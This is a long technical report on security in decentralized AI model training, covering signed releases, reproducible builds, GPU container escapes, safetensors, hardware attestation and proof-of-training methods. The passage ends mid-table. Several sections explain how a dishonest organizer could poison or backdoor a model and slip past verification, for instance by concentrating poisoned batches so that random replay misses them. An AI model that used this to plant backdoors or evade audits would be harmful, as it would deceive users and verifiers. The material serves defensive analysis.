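A file of weights only needs to contain numbers, but some file formats can also contain instructions that run code. Python programs often save data in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the data. One of those instructions can call any function on the computer, including one that deletes files or downloads malware. PyTorch, the most popular library for training models, has traditionally saved checkpoints this way. Opening a malicious checkpoint without special precautions can therefore run the attacker's program before the model is used.

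CrowdGPT avoids this problem by storing its weights as one long row of numbers in a fixed order. The client already has the code that turns them into a model. An attacker who replaced the file could ruin the model, but would need to find a bug in the client to run code on the host.

A plain format also allows a simple check, since the number of parameters determines the file size. CrowdGPT's description complicates this check by giving two parameter counts, 657,787,392 and about 502 million. At two bytes per parameter, the first would need a file of 1.32 gigabytes and the second about 1.0. The layer sizes in the description add up to the larger count, but the stated file size of about 1.0 gigabytes fits the smaller one. Some of the text is probably left over from an earlier version. A volunteer who noticed the difference would have to rely on the checksum.

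Unsafe file formats are more dangerous in decentralized training than in ordinary use because hosts repeatedly load other participants' files, such as checkpoints in Psyche and updates in Covenant-72B. If a client loaded these files as pickles without restrictions, one dishonest participant could attack every other host without the organizer's involvement.

Loading custom code, as Teutonic-I requires, creates a similar risk. Competitors in that run usually started from a rival's checkpoint. If the rules also let each winner supply the code, a dishonest competitor could have gained access to the others' machines by winning a round. An organizer could prevent this by fixing the code in advance and accepting only numerical weights from competitors.

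### Thieves posing as the organizer

In both 2024 and 2026, the malware reached participants through the official channel, under the official name. Neither Manifold nor The Block accuses the foundation of taking part in the first theft, and Likhith credits the maintainers with acting quickly in the second, but none of the three identifies the thieves. *Bittensor wallets drained*, from the cryptocurrency-theft tracker Web3 Is Going Just Great, noted in 2024 that it was not yet clear how the false version had got onto PyPI. Later that week, Manifold attributed this to leaked login details but didn't say who leaked them, and it could have been an insider.

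These cases document attacks on shared packages, and none shows an organizer attacking its own participants. They are weak evidence that no organizer has done so, because a participant whose key was stolen by a dishonest organizer would see what the victims of 2024 saw, an empty wallet some weeks after an ordinary update, and the organizer could blame a hacker.

A dishonest organizer could also do more damage than these thieves did. It wouldn't need stolen login details, and its malware could carry a valid signature. It could send the malware only to hosts with valuable wallets, so researchers who downloaded the client would receive a clean copy. In 2024 the foundation halted the chain, removed the package and told users to move their money to new wallets, but participants would not get that help if the organizer were the thief.

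An organizer has a lot to lose by attacking participants' machines, because participants would leave as soon as they found out, and a project with a future is usually worth more than what could be stolen from their wallets. This deterrent is weaker for an organizer that is about to close down or an employee who expects to leave before anyone notices.

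## Tests of the protections available to hosts

Some existing tools for checking releases would have caught the malicious Bittensor packages of 2024 and 2026. Other tools limit the damage a bad release can do if it gets through. Security researchers have attacked this second group heavily and have broken several.

### Public logs of signatures

Someone who stole BOINC's offline key could sign malware for a few chosen hosts without anyone else seeing it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The developer's software signs the package, discards the key and enters the signature in a public log. Before installing the package, a host can check that the signature came from the expected account and is in the log.

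Each entry in the log contributes to a single hash called the root. For four releases with hashes h₁ to h₄,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that the third release is in the log, the log's operator sends h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and the host recalculates the root. Even a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes for this. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept a copy of the root could detect it. (The operator could still show different roots to different people, so observers need to compare theirs.)

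An attacker with only leaked PyPI login details, as in 2024, couldn't have produced a valid signature. A log also makes it riskier for a dishonest organizer to send malware only to hosts with valuable wallets, because the special version would leave a public entry in it. But nobody inspects a package before its signature enters the log, so somebody has to watch for unexpected entries. Hosts must also require the signature check, or a package with no signed record, like the wallet library of 2026, will still get through.

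### Several keys for one update

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. It divides the signing among four roles:

- **Root** lists the keys for every role and how many of them must sign.
- **Targets** signs the hash and size of each file that clients may install.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of the current versions, so an attacker can't combine old and new files.
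- **Timestamp** signs a short statement of the latest snapshot, which soon expires.

Suppose version 5 of a client has a known flaw and version 6 fixes it. An attacker who controls a host's internet connection could keep offering version 5, which still has a valid signature. If the timestamp expires after a day, the client will detect within a day that its information is out of date.

TUF also improves on BOINC's way of replacing keys, in which the old key signs the new one. In TUF, enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign the change. If three of five must sign, a thief with one key can't introduce a key of their own.

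As with the shared keys for smart contracts, this does little against a dishonest organizer that holds all five keys. It also slows releases, and developers may be tempted to keep all the keys on one build server, where a single break-in would expose them.

### How two strangers check a build

Signatures and logs don't show whether a package matches its public source code. For that, developers need a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same file. Suppose Mira and Tom, who have never met, want to check a new client:

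1. They download the source code of the same version and confirm its hash.
2. They install the same versions of the compiler and every library.
3. They use the same build settings, including a fixed date in place of the computer's clock and a fixed order for the files.
4. They compile the client on separate machines.
5. Each calculates the hash of the result and publishes it.
6. They compare their hashes with each other and with the hash of the official package, leaving out any signature that the organizer added afterwards.

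If Mira and Tom both get the hash 9f3a but the official package has 41c7 (real hashes are much longer), the organizer's package differs from what the public source produces. The cause could be malware or an undocumented build setting, so they would next unpack both versions and look for the difference. If Mira's and Tom's hashes differ, the build isn't reproducible yet, and they can learn little about the official package from the comparison.

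This check would probably have exposed the 2026 wallet library, whose malicious code was in the compiled package but not on GitHub. It can't expose malicious code in the public source or code inserted by a compromised compiler that both strangers use, because both builds would contain the same malware. Training clients also depend on Nvidia's drivers and math libraries, much of which the company distributes only in compiled form, so Mira and Tom can confirm that they have the same copy but not what is in it.

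### Containers that let the GPU through

Unlike a virtual machine, a container shares the host's operating system. Most containers that use an Nvidia GPU depend on Nvidia's Container Toolkit to connect them to the driver. The toolkit makes part of this connection with high privileges on the host, before the container's restrictions are all in force.

In 2024 researchers at the security company Wiz found that a malicious container image (the package of files from which a container starts) could exploit this step. The toolkit checked a list of files inside the container and then attached them one at a time. In the researchers' image, attaching the first file replaced the second with a link to the host's entire file system. The container could then read every file on the host. It couldn't change those files directly, but it could use the program that manages containers to start a new container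 with full privileges.

Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported that Nvidia's first patch, in September 2024, was incomplete. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, also described a way around the patch that worked in versions up to 1.17.3. Nvidia fixed both problems in version 1.17.4. The original flaw also affected gVisor, a stronger type of container from Google, although Wiz found that the last step of the attack, gaining full control, might need changes to work there.

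Another escape followed within months. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 that an attacker could exploit with a three-line image recipe. One of the toolkit's privileged helper programs accepted settings from the image, including one that made the program load the attacker's code. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin in July.

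Wiz was mainly concerned about cloud companies whose customers share machines, but a participant who runs an organizer's image faces a similar risk. Wiz advises owners to update machines that run untrusted or public images first, and notes that a machine can be at risk even if it isn't reachable from the internet. Both attacks require control of the image, so a participant who builds the image and installs only the client inside it is safer than one who runs the organizer's image.

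Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells security products, but good evidence supports its advice, since Nvidia confirmed and repaired the flaws. BOINC's virtual machines didn't work with GPUs, but many computers can now give a virtual machine a whole graphics card. The owner can't use the card while the virtual machine has it, which is inconvenient on a home computer with only one.

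A virtual machine protects only what is outside it, so malware running inside it can still steal a wallet key or Hugging Face token that the participant has put there. The malware can also attack other devices on the home network unless a firewall blocks it.

### Safe files and unsafe loaders

Safetensors is a Hugging Face file format meant to replace pickle for storing weights. A file contains a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. Unlike pickle, the format has no instructions for the computer to carry out.

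In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week testing the library that reads safetensors files. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings. None was of high severity, and none allowed someone to run code by loading a safetensors file with the library. The most interesting finding was that anyone could add data to the end of a file so that one program read it as a harmless model and another read it as a backdoored one. To demonstrate this, the consultants made their report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive.

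The tool for converting old files was riskier because it opened them with pickle, so converting a suspicious model to the safe format could run any malware it contained. Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings and made the library reject extra data. For the conversion tool, it added only a warning and a confirmation step.

EleutherAI, one of the organizations that commissioned the audit, announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The title is fair with regard to running code, but the consultants also reported finding "significant flaws", and two people can't examine everything in a week.

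Participants could instead keep using pickle files and restrict what the files can do. PyTorch has a setting that is supposed to load only weights, but OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reports that in versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run commands even with this setting on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

A model file in a safe format such as safetensors can still cause harm if the software that handles it is flawed. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that three libraries could run code hidden in a model's settings. The libraries came from Nvidia, Salesforce and a group that included Apple, and two of them worked only with safetensors files. The team had found no real attacks by December 2025, and the developers have since fixed all three libraries.

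Hugging Face's own libraries had similar flaws. Its transformers library has a setting meant to stop code in a model's repository from running. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how a single entry in a model's settings file could bypass it if the user had installed an optional package. The diffusers library checked a model's settings and then downloaded the model separately. An attacker could swap the settings in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

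A training client can avoid most of these problems by including the model's code and settings and accepting only arrays of numbers with the expected shape from the network.

### Attestation in both directions

In the earlier example of the Authorizer's package check, a cheat could keep a clean copy of the client, calculate r = H(n, C) from it and run something else. Attestation uses a secret key inside the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor measures the program it has loaded into a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and signs the result:

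s = Sign(k, (M, n))

Here k is the processor's secret key, M is the hash of the loaded program, and n is a random number from the checker. The checker uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that k belongs to a genuine processor, then compares M with the hash it expects. Having a clean copy of the client no longer helps a cheater, because nobody can sign a false M without k.

An organizer can use this to check hosts, and participants or the public can use it to check a coordinator. For example, Pluralis could have run its reducers in protected areas and published their source code. Contributors could then have compiled the code and compared its hash with M to confirm that the reducers ran the published averaging program. They would have needed a reproducible build, since otherwise they would have had no hash of their own to compare.

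Like a smart contract, an attested program can still apply unfair rules or work from false inputs. This protection also requires hardware that supports it. Nvidia offers it on datacenter processors such as the H100, but most contributors to Pluralis-8B used gaming cards, which generally lack it.

### When the machine's owner is the suspect

Trusted execution environments are meant to keep data private and computations correct on servers that users don't control, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. In October 2025 researchers showed how someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections. They put a device between the server's processor and its memory and recorded everything that passed between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

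The processor encrypts its memory, but the same value always produces the same encrypted result under the same key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies this as the common cause of three physical attacks published that autumn. As a simplified example, suppose a processor works through the secret 1011 one digit at a time and writes each digit to the same place in memory. An observer who sees the encrypted values X, Y, X, X knows that the secret is either 1011 or 0100, and can test both against the matching public key to find out which is right.

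With this kind of information, the researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also used stolen keys to get around Nvidia's GPU protection, so that a machine could pass the check while running AI software with no protection.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because its design was never meant to withstand physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. Some attacks don't need physical access. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a flaw in February 2025 that let attackers load malicious microcode (the processor's internal instructions) on AMD systems.

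Physical attacks matter most when an organizer is checking a machine the suspect owns, such as a home computer, because the suspect can open it. For someone already paying for eight B200s, $1,000 of equipment is a small extra expense, though the attack also takes skill. A participant who rents a cloud server can't normally open it, so attestation works better there.

Participants who use attestation to check a coordinator face the same problem. A dishonest organizer can physically attack a server in its own office, but would need a large cloud company's help to attack one in that company's datacenter. An intruder working over the internet would have no physical access to either server. Attestation therefore protects better against a hacked organizer than against a dishonest one.

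Moving the coordinator to the cloud isn't enough by itself, because a dishonest organizer could extract a key from a similar machine it owns and use it to sign false statements about the coordinator. Participants would also need the cloud company to confirm that the processor whose key signed the statements is in its datacenter.

### What the current networks use

"Unknown" in this table means that it is not established whether a network uses the protection. It doesn't mean that the protection is missing.

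| Network or software | Signed releases or public log | Several keys for updates | Reproducible builds | Isolation of the client | Weights that can't carry code | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the Authorizer checks the client by an unknown method |
| Psyche | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
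| Covenant-72B | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| INTELLECT-2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; hosts can check a hash | Unknown |
| Teutonic-I | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, the model requires custom code | Unknown |
| Bittensor's chain and tools | Signed record of origin for the wallet library; public log unknown | Two approvals for chain upgrades; unknown for the tools | Yes for the chain; unknown for the tools | Unknown | Not applicable | Unknown |
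| CrowdGPT | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Bittensor's row is the most complete, but its strongest entries concern the program that runs the blockchain. The thefts came through the tools that participants install, and less is known about those tools.

Pluralis reduced one risk to hosts by having clients send out their own measurements. Avraham and colleagues explain that its usual monitoring system would have had to connect to every contributor's machine, which would have meant opening another port to the internet. The change protects hosts against outsiders but not against the organizer, because a malicious client could still send out anything else it found.

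Participants can isolate the client or move their wallets to another device without anyone's permission, but they depend on the organizer for signing logs, shared keys and reproducible builds. An organizer that wants to show it can be trusted could start by publishing which of these three it uses.

### Two hosts and one bad release

Suppose an attacker steals the login details for a training client's package account and uploads a version that steals keys. The public source code stays clean, and the malicious version remains available for 55 hours, as in the 2026 Bittensor case.

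Alice's client updates itself every day and can read all her files. Her computer also holds a wallet with $5,000 in it. Omar has pinned his client, meaning that it stays on one version until he changes it. He waits seven days before accepting a new release, and then requires a valid signature and two matching builds by strangers. His client runs in a virtual machine with its own graphics card, a firewall that blocks his home network and a wallet containing $50. (All the amounts are invented.)

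| Time after the upload | Alice | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | The client installs the bad version, which copies her wallet key, passwords and access tokens | The old version keeps running |
| 55 hours | The organizer removes the package, but the thief still has her keys | The bad version disappears before he considers it |
| Afterwards | She has to reinstall her system, replace every password and move any money left to a new wallet | He has nothing to repair |

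Now suppose that the attacker also controls the source code and enough signing keys, or that the organizer is the attacker. The signatures are valid and the strangers' builds match, so only the waiting period might save Omar. If other people discover half of the remaining bad releases every two days, the share still undiscovered after seven days is

2^(−7/2) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. That may be optimistic, because the thief of 2024 began emptying wallets about six weeks after uploading the false version.

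If Omar installs the bad release, he can lose the $50 and any access token in the virtual machine. The attacker can also use his graphics card and send harmful updates in his name. His other files remain safe unless the malware escapes from the virtual machine. If he had instead run the organizer's image in a container with version 1.17.7 of Nvidia's toolkit, the attacker could have taken over the whole computer.

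Omar's caution also creates a risk, because a pinned client misses security fixes. Nearly three months after Hugging Face repaired the transformers flaw, Pluto Security found that about 23% of the library's weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Download counts don't show how many people use a version, but many users had clearly not moved to the fixed one. Omar would have to follow security announcements and make exceptions to his seven-day rule for urgent repairs. An attacker could exploit those exceptions by describing a malicious release as an urgent repair.

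He also needs a run that doesn't require the newest client. Otherwise he would have to drop out for a week after each release or give up his waiting period.

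## Methods for proving that weights came from a stated training process

Two strangers can check client software by each compiling it and comparing the results. Checking a model this way would require repeating the whole training run, and rounding differences between processors would probably produce different weights even if everyone was honest.

An organizer would need to prove that the published weights result from this code, this data, these starting weights and these accepted updates. For each round t of the run,

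θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), D(t), U(t))

where F is the published code, θ the weights, D the training text for that round and U the accepted updates. The claim has to hold for every round from the published starting weights to the file people download. One false round makes it false.

A hash identifies a file and a signature shows who approved it, but neither proves how the weights in the file were produced. *DeRelayL* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to exploit this when participants take turns training a model. A dishonest participant adds random noise to the weights it received. The altered file has a new hash, just as a trained one would, so the participant can claim to have done the work. An organizer who adds a backdoor after the run can also publish a valid hash of the result.

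### Logs that a checker partly recomputes

In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer keeps a log. It saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A checker loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and compares its own result W′ with the next checkpoint W in the log. The interval passes if

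distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where the tolerance δ allows for differences between processors.

Repeating every interval between checkpoints would take as much computation as the training, so the checker repeats only those in which the weights moved furthest. If one pass through the data has 1,000 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every ten, there are 100 intervals, and repeating five of them takes 5% of the training computation. Jia and colleagues reason that steps in real training are usually small, while someone faking a log without doing the training would need some large jumps to reach the final weights.

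The starting weights need checking too. If they are random, a statistical test can show whether they fit the stated distribution. If they come from an earlier model, that model needs its own log. Nous Research planned to base a run on a ByteDance model, and that run's starting weights would be hard to check unless ByteDance also published a log.

Storing the weights is expensive but not prohibitive. With 20 participants per round, Covenant-72B would have needed about 4,700 rounds. Saving its 144 gigabytes of weights after every round would take about 670 terabytes in total, and saving them only after every hundredth round would take about 7 terabytes.

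Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle who had trained a stolen model and to catch workers who skipped their share. A dishonest organizer is a different problem because it does all the training and adds something extra. It could tamper during intervals in which the weights moved little, since the checker is unlikely to repeat them. It could also exploit the tolerance δ, which Jia and colleagues suggest setting to the average size of a few updates. A tampered interval could then end about one ordinary training step away from the honest result and still pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that more than one checkpoint may lie within the tolerance.

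An organizer might also lie about the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing the examples in a log with others that produce almost the same updates, so a log that passes verification doesn't prove which text the trainer used. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes further attacks.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the checker tests each checkpoint on the text that the log lists immediately before it. This requires no retraining. But the model still predicts the listed text well if the trainer also used data missing from the log. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the method couldn't reliably detect added data. Someone planting 250 poisoned documents would be adding data in this way.

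Liu and Sharma's system records every training step. It computes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, hashes the batch, and adds a signed entry to a chain in which each entry depends on the one before. It then replays a random 1% of the steps exactly. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the largest they tested, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

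If a trainer tampers with m steps and the system replays each step with probability p, the chance that it replays none of the tampered ones is

(1 − p)^m

If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, an attacker who puts one poisoned document in each of 250 steps has about an 8% chance of escaping replay. Liu and Sharma also spread their test attacks evenly through training, and they report near-certain detection of harmful amounts. But an attacker could concentrate the poison in a few steps. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, four fully poisoned batches created a strong backdoor. At the same 1% replay rate, four tampered steps would escape replay 96% of the time. Catching at least one of them with 99% probability would require replaying about 68% of the run.

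The signing and replaying also happen on the trainer's own machine, in a deliberately scrambled program that the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. The program has a weakness similar to that of a secret key hidden inside Pluralis's client. Their formal proof assumes a stronger, cryptographic form of attestation, which they replaced to make the system faster.

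### A referee for two conflicting results

Gensyn's Verde, described by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), does not need an error tolerance. A client gives the same training job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if their final hashes match. If the hashes differ, a referee with very little computing power finds a step where the trainers' computations diverge and recomputes only that step. The client gets the right result if at least one trainer is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

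Suppose Nina and Raj each run the same 100,000 steps from the same starting weights but end with different hashes. In the simplest version of the method, they have a hash of the weights after every step:

1. The referee asks both for their hash after step 50,000. The hashes match, so the dispute is about something later.
2. Their hashes after step 75,000 differ, so it lies between the two.
3. Each further question halves the range. After 17 questions only one step is left, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072.
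4. That step consists of, say, 10,000 operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Another 14 halvings are enough to isolate one, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384.
5. Nina and Raj agree on the inputs to that operation but not on its output. The referee performs it and learns who was wrong.

The referee has asked 31 questions and performed one operation out of a billion.

Verde doesn't use strict halving. Hashing a model with 8 billion parameters and its training state took about 15 seconds, so trainers save and hash only some checkpoints and repeat parts of the run if a dispute arises. If they produce N checkpoints at each level of the search, the share of the run they have to repeat is

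1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With N = 2 (strict halving), this could be the whole run. With N = 100, it is about 1%, three rounds of questions are enough for 100,000 steps, and the trainers need a few terabytes of storage for the 8-billion-parameter model.

A dishonest participant might give inconsistent answers in the search for the step and the search for the operation. To prevent this, Verde builds each checkpoint's hash from the hashes of all the operations in the step, the same way a public log builds its root. The referee can then check that the list of operations matches the checkpoint hash it already has.

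Training everything twice at least doubles the computation. Arun and colleagues estimate the total at less than ten times that of ordinary training. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee still accepts a false result.

Verde protects a client from the trainers it hires, and in a decentralized run the client would normally be the organizer. Protecting the public from the organizer would require an independent group to repeat the training on the published data and someone else to act as referee. A smart contract could in principle be the referee, but Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that training uses, and Arun and colleagues left that problem to future work.

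Optimistic verification takes less computation because it accepts a result without repeating the run unless someone challenges it. However, someone must still be able to repeat the run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about optimistic verifiable training, a 2024 method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh in which an outside auditor repeats the training. Few outsiders could credibly threaten to repeat a run the size of Covenant-72B.

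### Making different processors agree to the last bit

A difference in the last digit of a single weight changes the whole hash. If Nina and Raj were both honest but used different GPUs, their hashes would probably differ almost from the start, and the referee would rule against one of them because of a rounding difference.

Gensyn's RepOps library is designed to prevent this by making every processor add numbers in the same order. When a GPU multiplies two tables of numbers, each entry of the result is a separate sum. With RepOps, the GPU can compute many entries at once, but it adds the terms within each sum one after another.

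Besides adding numbers in different orders, processors also differ in how they round. Some round once when they calculate a × b + c, while others round after each operation (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The product is 1.0201, so the answer is 0 if the processor rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, but 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. RepOps always rounds after each operation. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero, as Apple's graphics processors do, and calculates each random number from a seed and a position instead of using the manufacturer's generator.

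Srivastava and colleagues instead calculated with extra digits, rounded afterwards and recorded some of the rounding decisions so that the auditor could repeat them. According to Arun and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, this slowed training by 20% to 40% and produced 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would be 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. They add that extra digits don't guarantee a match. RepOps needed no such records but slowed a model with about a billion parameters by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on a much weaker T4.

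In 2025 RepOps worked only on one GPU at a time. The strongest evidence that it can be extended to many GPUs is Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters that Gensyn trained on 48 H100s. The system fixes the order in which the GPUs combine their corrections to the weights, and the order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Gensyn recorded a hash at each of the 80,957 steps and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Its audit program can replay any step on a single machine, such as a Mac or a computer with a gaming card.

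At the speed Gensyn measured on a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to check an ordinary step and nearly two and a half years to check the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to each check a part. One H100 could check the stretch between two checkpoints in about a day, so around 810 volunteers with one H100 each could check most of the run in a day and the slower final part in two. Donaghy and colleagues give no figure for how much outsiders have checked.

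On the full cluster, ordinary software ran about five times faster than the reproducible version, and hashing added another six seconds to each step. Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation to save time, and the loss was about 0.2 higher than in an ordinary version of the same run. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, though that model had trained on ten times as much text.

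The audit has two gaps. First, RepOps is proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn's library to check Gensyn's run, and a flaw in the library could produce the same error on every machine. Second, a complete audit would show that the weights came from the published data, but not that its 332 million documents are free of poison. Others can at least search the published data for poison, which they couldn't do with text an organizer used and never disclosed.

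Other groups are working on exact arithmetic. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses bit-identical training in a 4-bit number format across different platforms. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical outputs from one important type of layer on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only when running a finished model. The slowdown from exact repeatability may also shrink. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable. The software initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version cut the loss to about 34%. Its developers have extended it to reinforcement learning, the type of training used in INTELLECT-2.

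### Proofs that don't require repeating the work

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a second trainer. The prover turns a calculation into a set of equations and produces a short proof that they hold. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or the data, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

The difficulty is in producing the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training a model is much harder to prove than using one because training is long and often random, and each step builds on the last. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation being proved. At that rate, a proof for Covenant-72B would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as the largest training runs of 2025.

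The size of the largest model proved so far depends on what the proof covers:

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update to all the weights | 10 million parameters | Less than a second per update | Liu and Sharma |
| Each update to all the weights (Kaizen, 2024) | VGG-11, an image model, or 125 million parameters; sources differ | About 15 minutes per step | Liang and colleagues; Arun and colleagues |
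| Each update to a small add-on, with the main model fixed | Language model, size not established | 16.8 seconds per step | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
| The finished model's result on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

Proving changes to a small add-on is much more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that a laptop could check the final proof of a whole fine-tuning run in 181 milliseconds. The method might suit an organizer that only adapts an existing model, but the proof doesn't cover how the original model was trained.

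Liang and colleagues scaled their method to 13 billion parameters by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a fingerprint that matches no other weights. An auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the committed weights predict it. The trainer has to commit first because a trainer who already knew the text could tune the model to it. Liang and colleagues calculated their reported times by adding up measurements of the main operations, not by timing a complete proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classifies such proofs separately from proofs of every training step. These proofs add little for a model with public weights, such as Covenant-72B, because anyone can run the same test directly.

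Even a proof of every training step would only show that the trainer used the data it had committed to. If the data are secret, outsiders can't check them for poisoning. The survey describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit, which lets auditors later ask questions about the committed data and get answers with proofs.

### Signed statements from the hardware

Attested hardware avoids the need to repeat the training or produce enormous proofs. The processor could sign a statement containing the hash of the training program, the starting weights, the batch and the resulting update. If the starting weights in each statement matched the weights produced by the previous step, the statements would together document the run. Results wouldn't have to match across different GPUs, because nobody would repeat the computation.

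The main drawback is that most owners of gaming cards couldn't take part. The method also fails if someone extracts a processor's key, because they could then sign a false history without doing any training.

An old signed statement is also harder to check than an old calculation. Auditors can replay a step of Open-1B years from now if they have the files and software. But if they learn that someone stole a signing key, they can't tell from the signatures alone which earlier statements were false. Spot checks by recomputation would help, but they would bring back the requirement that the arithmetic match.

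### What many participants add to the proof

Open-1B was trained on one company's cluster, but in a decentralized run like Covenant-72B's, each round depends on updates from other people's machines. A proof for Covenant-72B would have to show that all the accepted updates came from honest training, that the validator followed its rules in choosing them, and that the hosts averaged them correctly.

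Averaging the updates is the easiest part to prove, because anyone with the starting weights and the accepted updates can repeat it without training anything. If each value in Covenant-72B's compressed updates took 2 bits plus 12 bits for its position, an update was about 2 gigabytes. All the updates from 20 participants over 4,700 rounds would then take about 190 terabytes. That is less than a third of the space needed to store a checkpoint from every round, and the checkpoints can be recalculated from the updates.

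Checking the training behind a single update is much harder, partly because of the compression. To repeat one participant's round, a checker would need the leftovers the client carried over from compressing earlier updates, which are about as large as the model. Saving these for every participant in every round would take about 14,000 terabytes. Without them, the checker would also have to repeat that participant's earlier rounds. An organizer could have clients discard the leftovers at regular intervals, which would make checks easier but might slow the training.

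The referee's search would be only slightly longer. It would take 37 halvings: 13 to find the round, five to find the participant, five to find the step among the 30 local ones, and 14 to find the operation. But every participant's machine would have to produce bit-identical results, including during compression.

The tests described so far can't detect an update that was left out of the record. In the earlier example, the validator chose Ana, Ben and Dan and rejected Cleo. Suppose a fifth participant, Eva, also sent a good update and the validator deleted it. A record listing only the other four would still pass, because their updates, scores and average would all be correct.

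To expose this, Eva needs evidence that she sent her update in time. Every participant could post a hash of their update in a public log before the deadline, and the validator would then have to give a result for each hash. But Eva could post a hash, never upload the update and complain that the validator had ignored her. Independent witnesses who report which updates arrived, like those in Psyche, could help settle the dispute, as long as most of them were honest.

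*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes a cryptographic receipt for each round that links the combined result to the updates, the filtering rule and the treatment of participants who dropped out. New rules would take effect only after a waiting period, so an organizer couldn't change them after seeing the results. Onobhayedo and Oamen have designed this system but not built it.

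A proof for Pluralis-8B would also have to account for network delays, because the average depended partly on which hosts' messages reached the reducers in time. A published seed cannot reproduce that, so Pluralis would have had to record which hosts each reducer included. A checker repeating one host's work would also need the intermediate results that the host received from neighbouring stages.

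A proof of Covenant-72B's shared rounds wouldn't cover the final training that Covenant AI did offline. That phase might be the easiest to make auditable, because it involved no outside updates. By the usual rule of thumb, it took only about 1.7 times as much computation as training Open-1B. However, the model was 45 times larger, and Gensyn's method would have made the training several times more expensive.

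## What outsiders can check in models already released

No organizer is known to have published a proof of training for any of the five models in the table below. Outsiders can still compare the organizers' accounts of the runs with the files they published. A dash means the sources in the bottom row don't cover the item, though it may be public.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Teutonic-I |
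|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public | Public for the first run | Public, before and after chat tuning | – | Public, but without tokenizer files |
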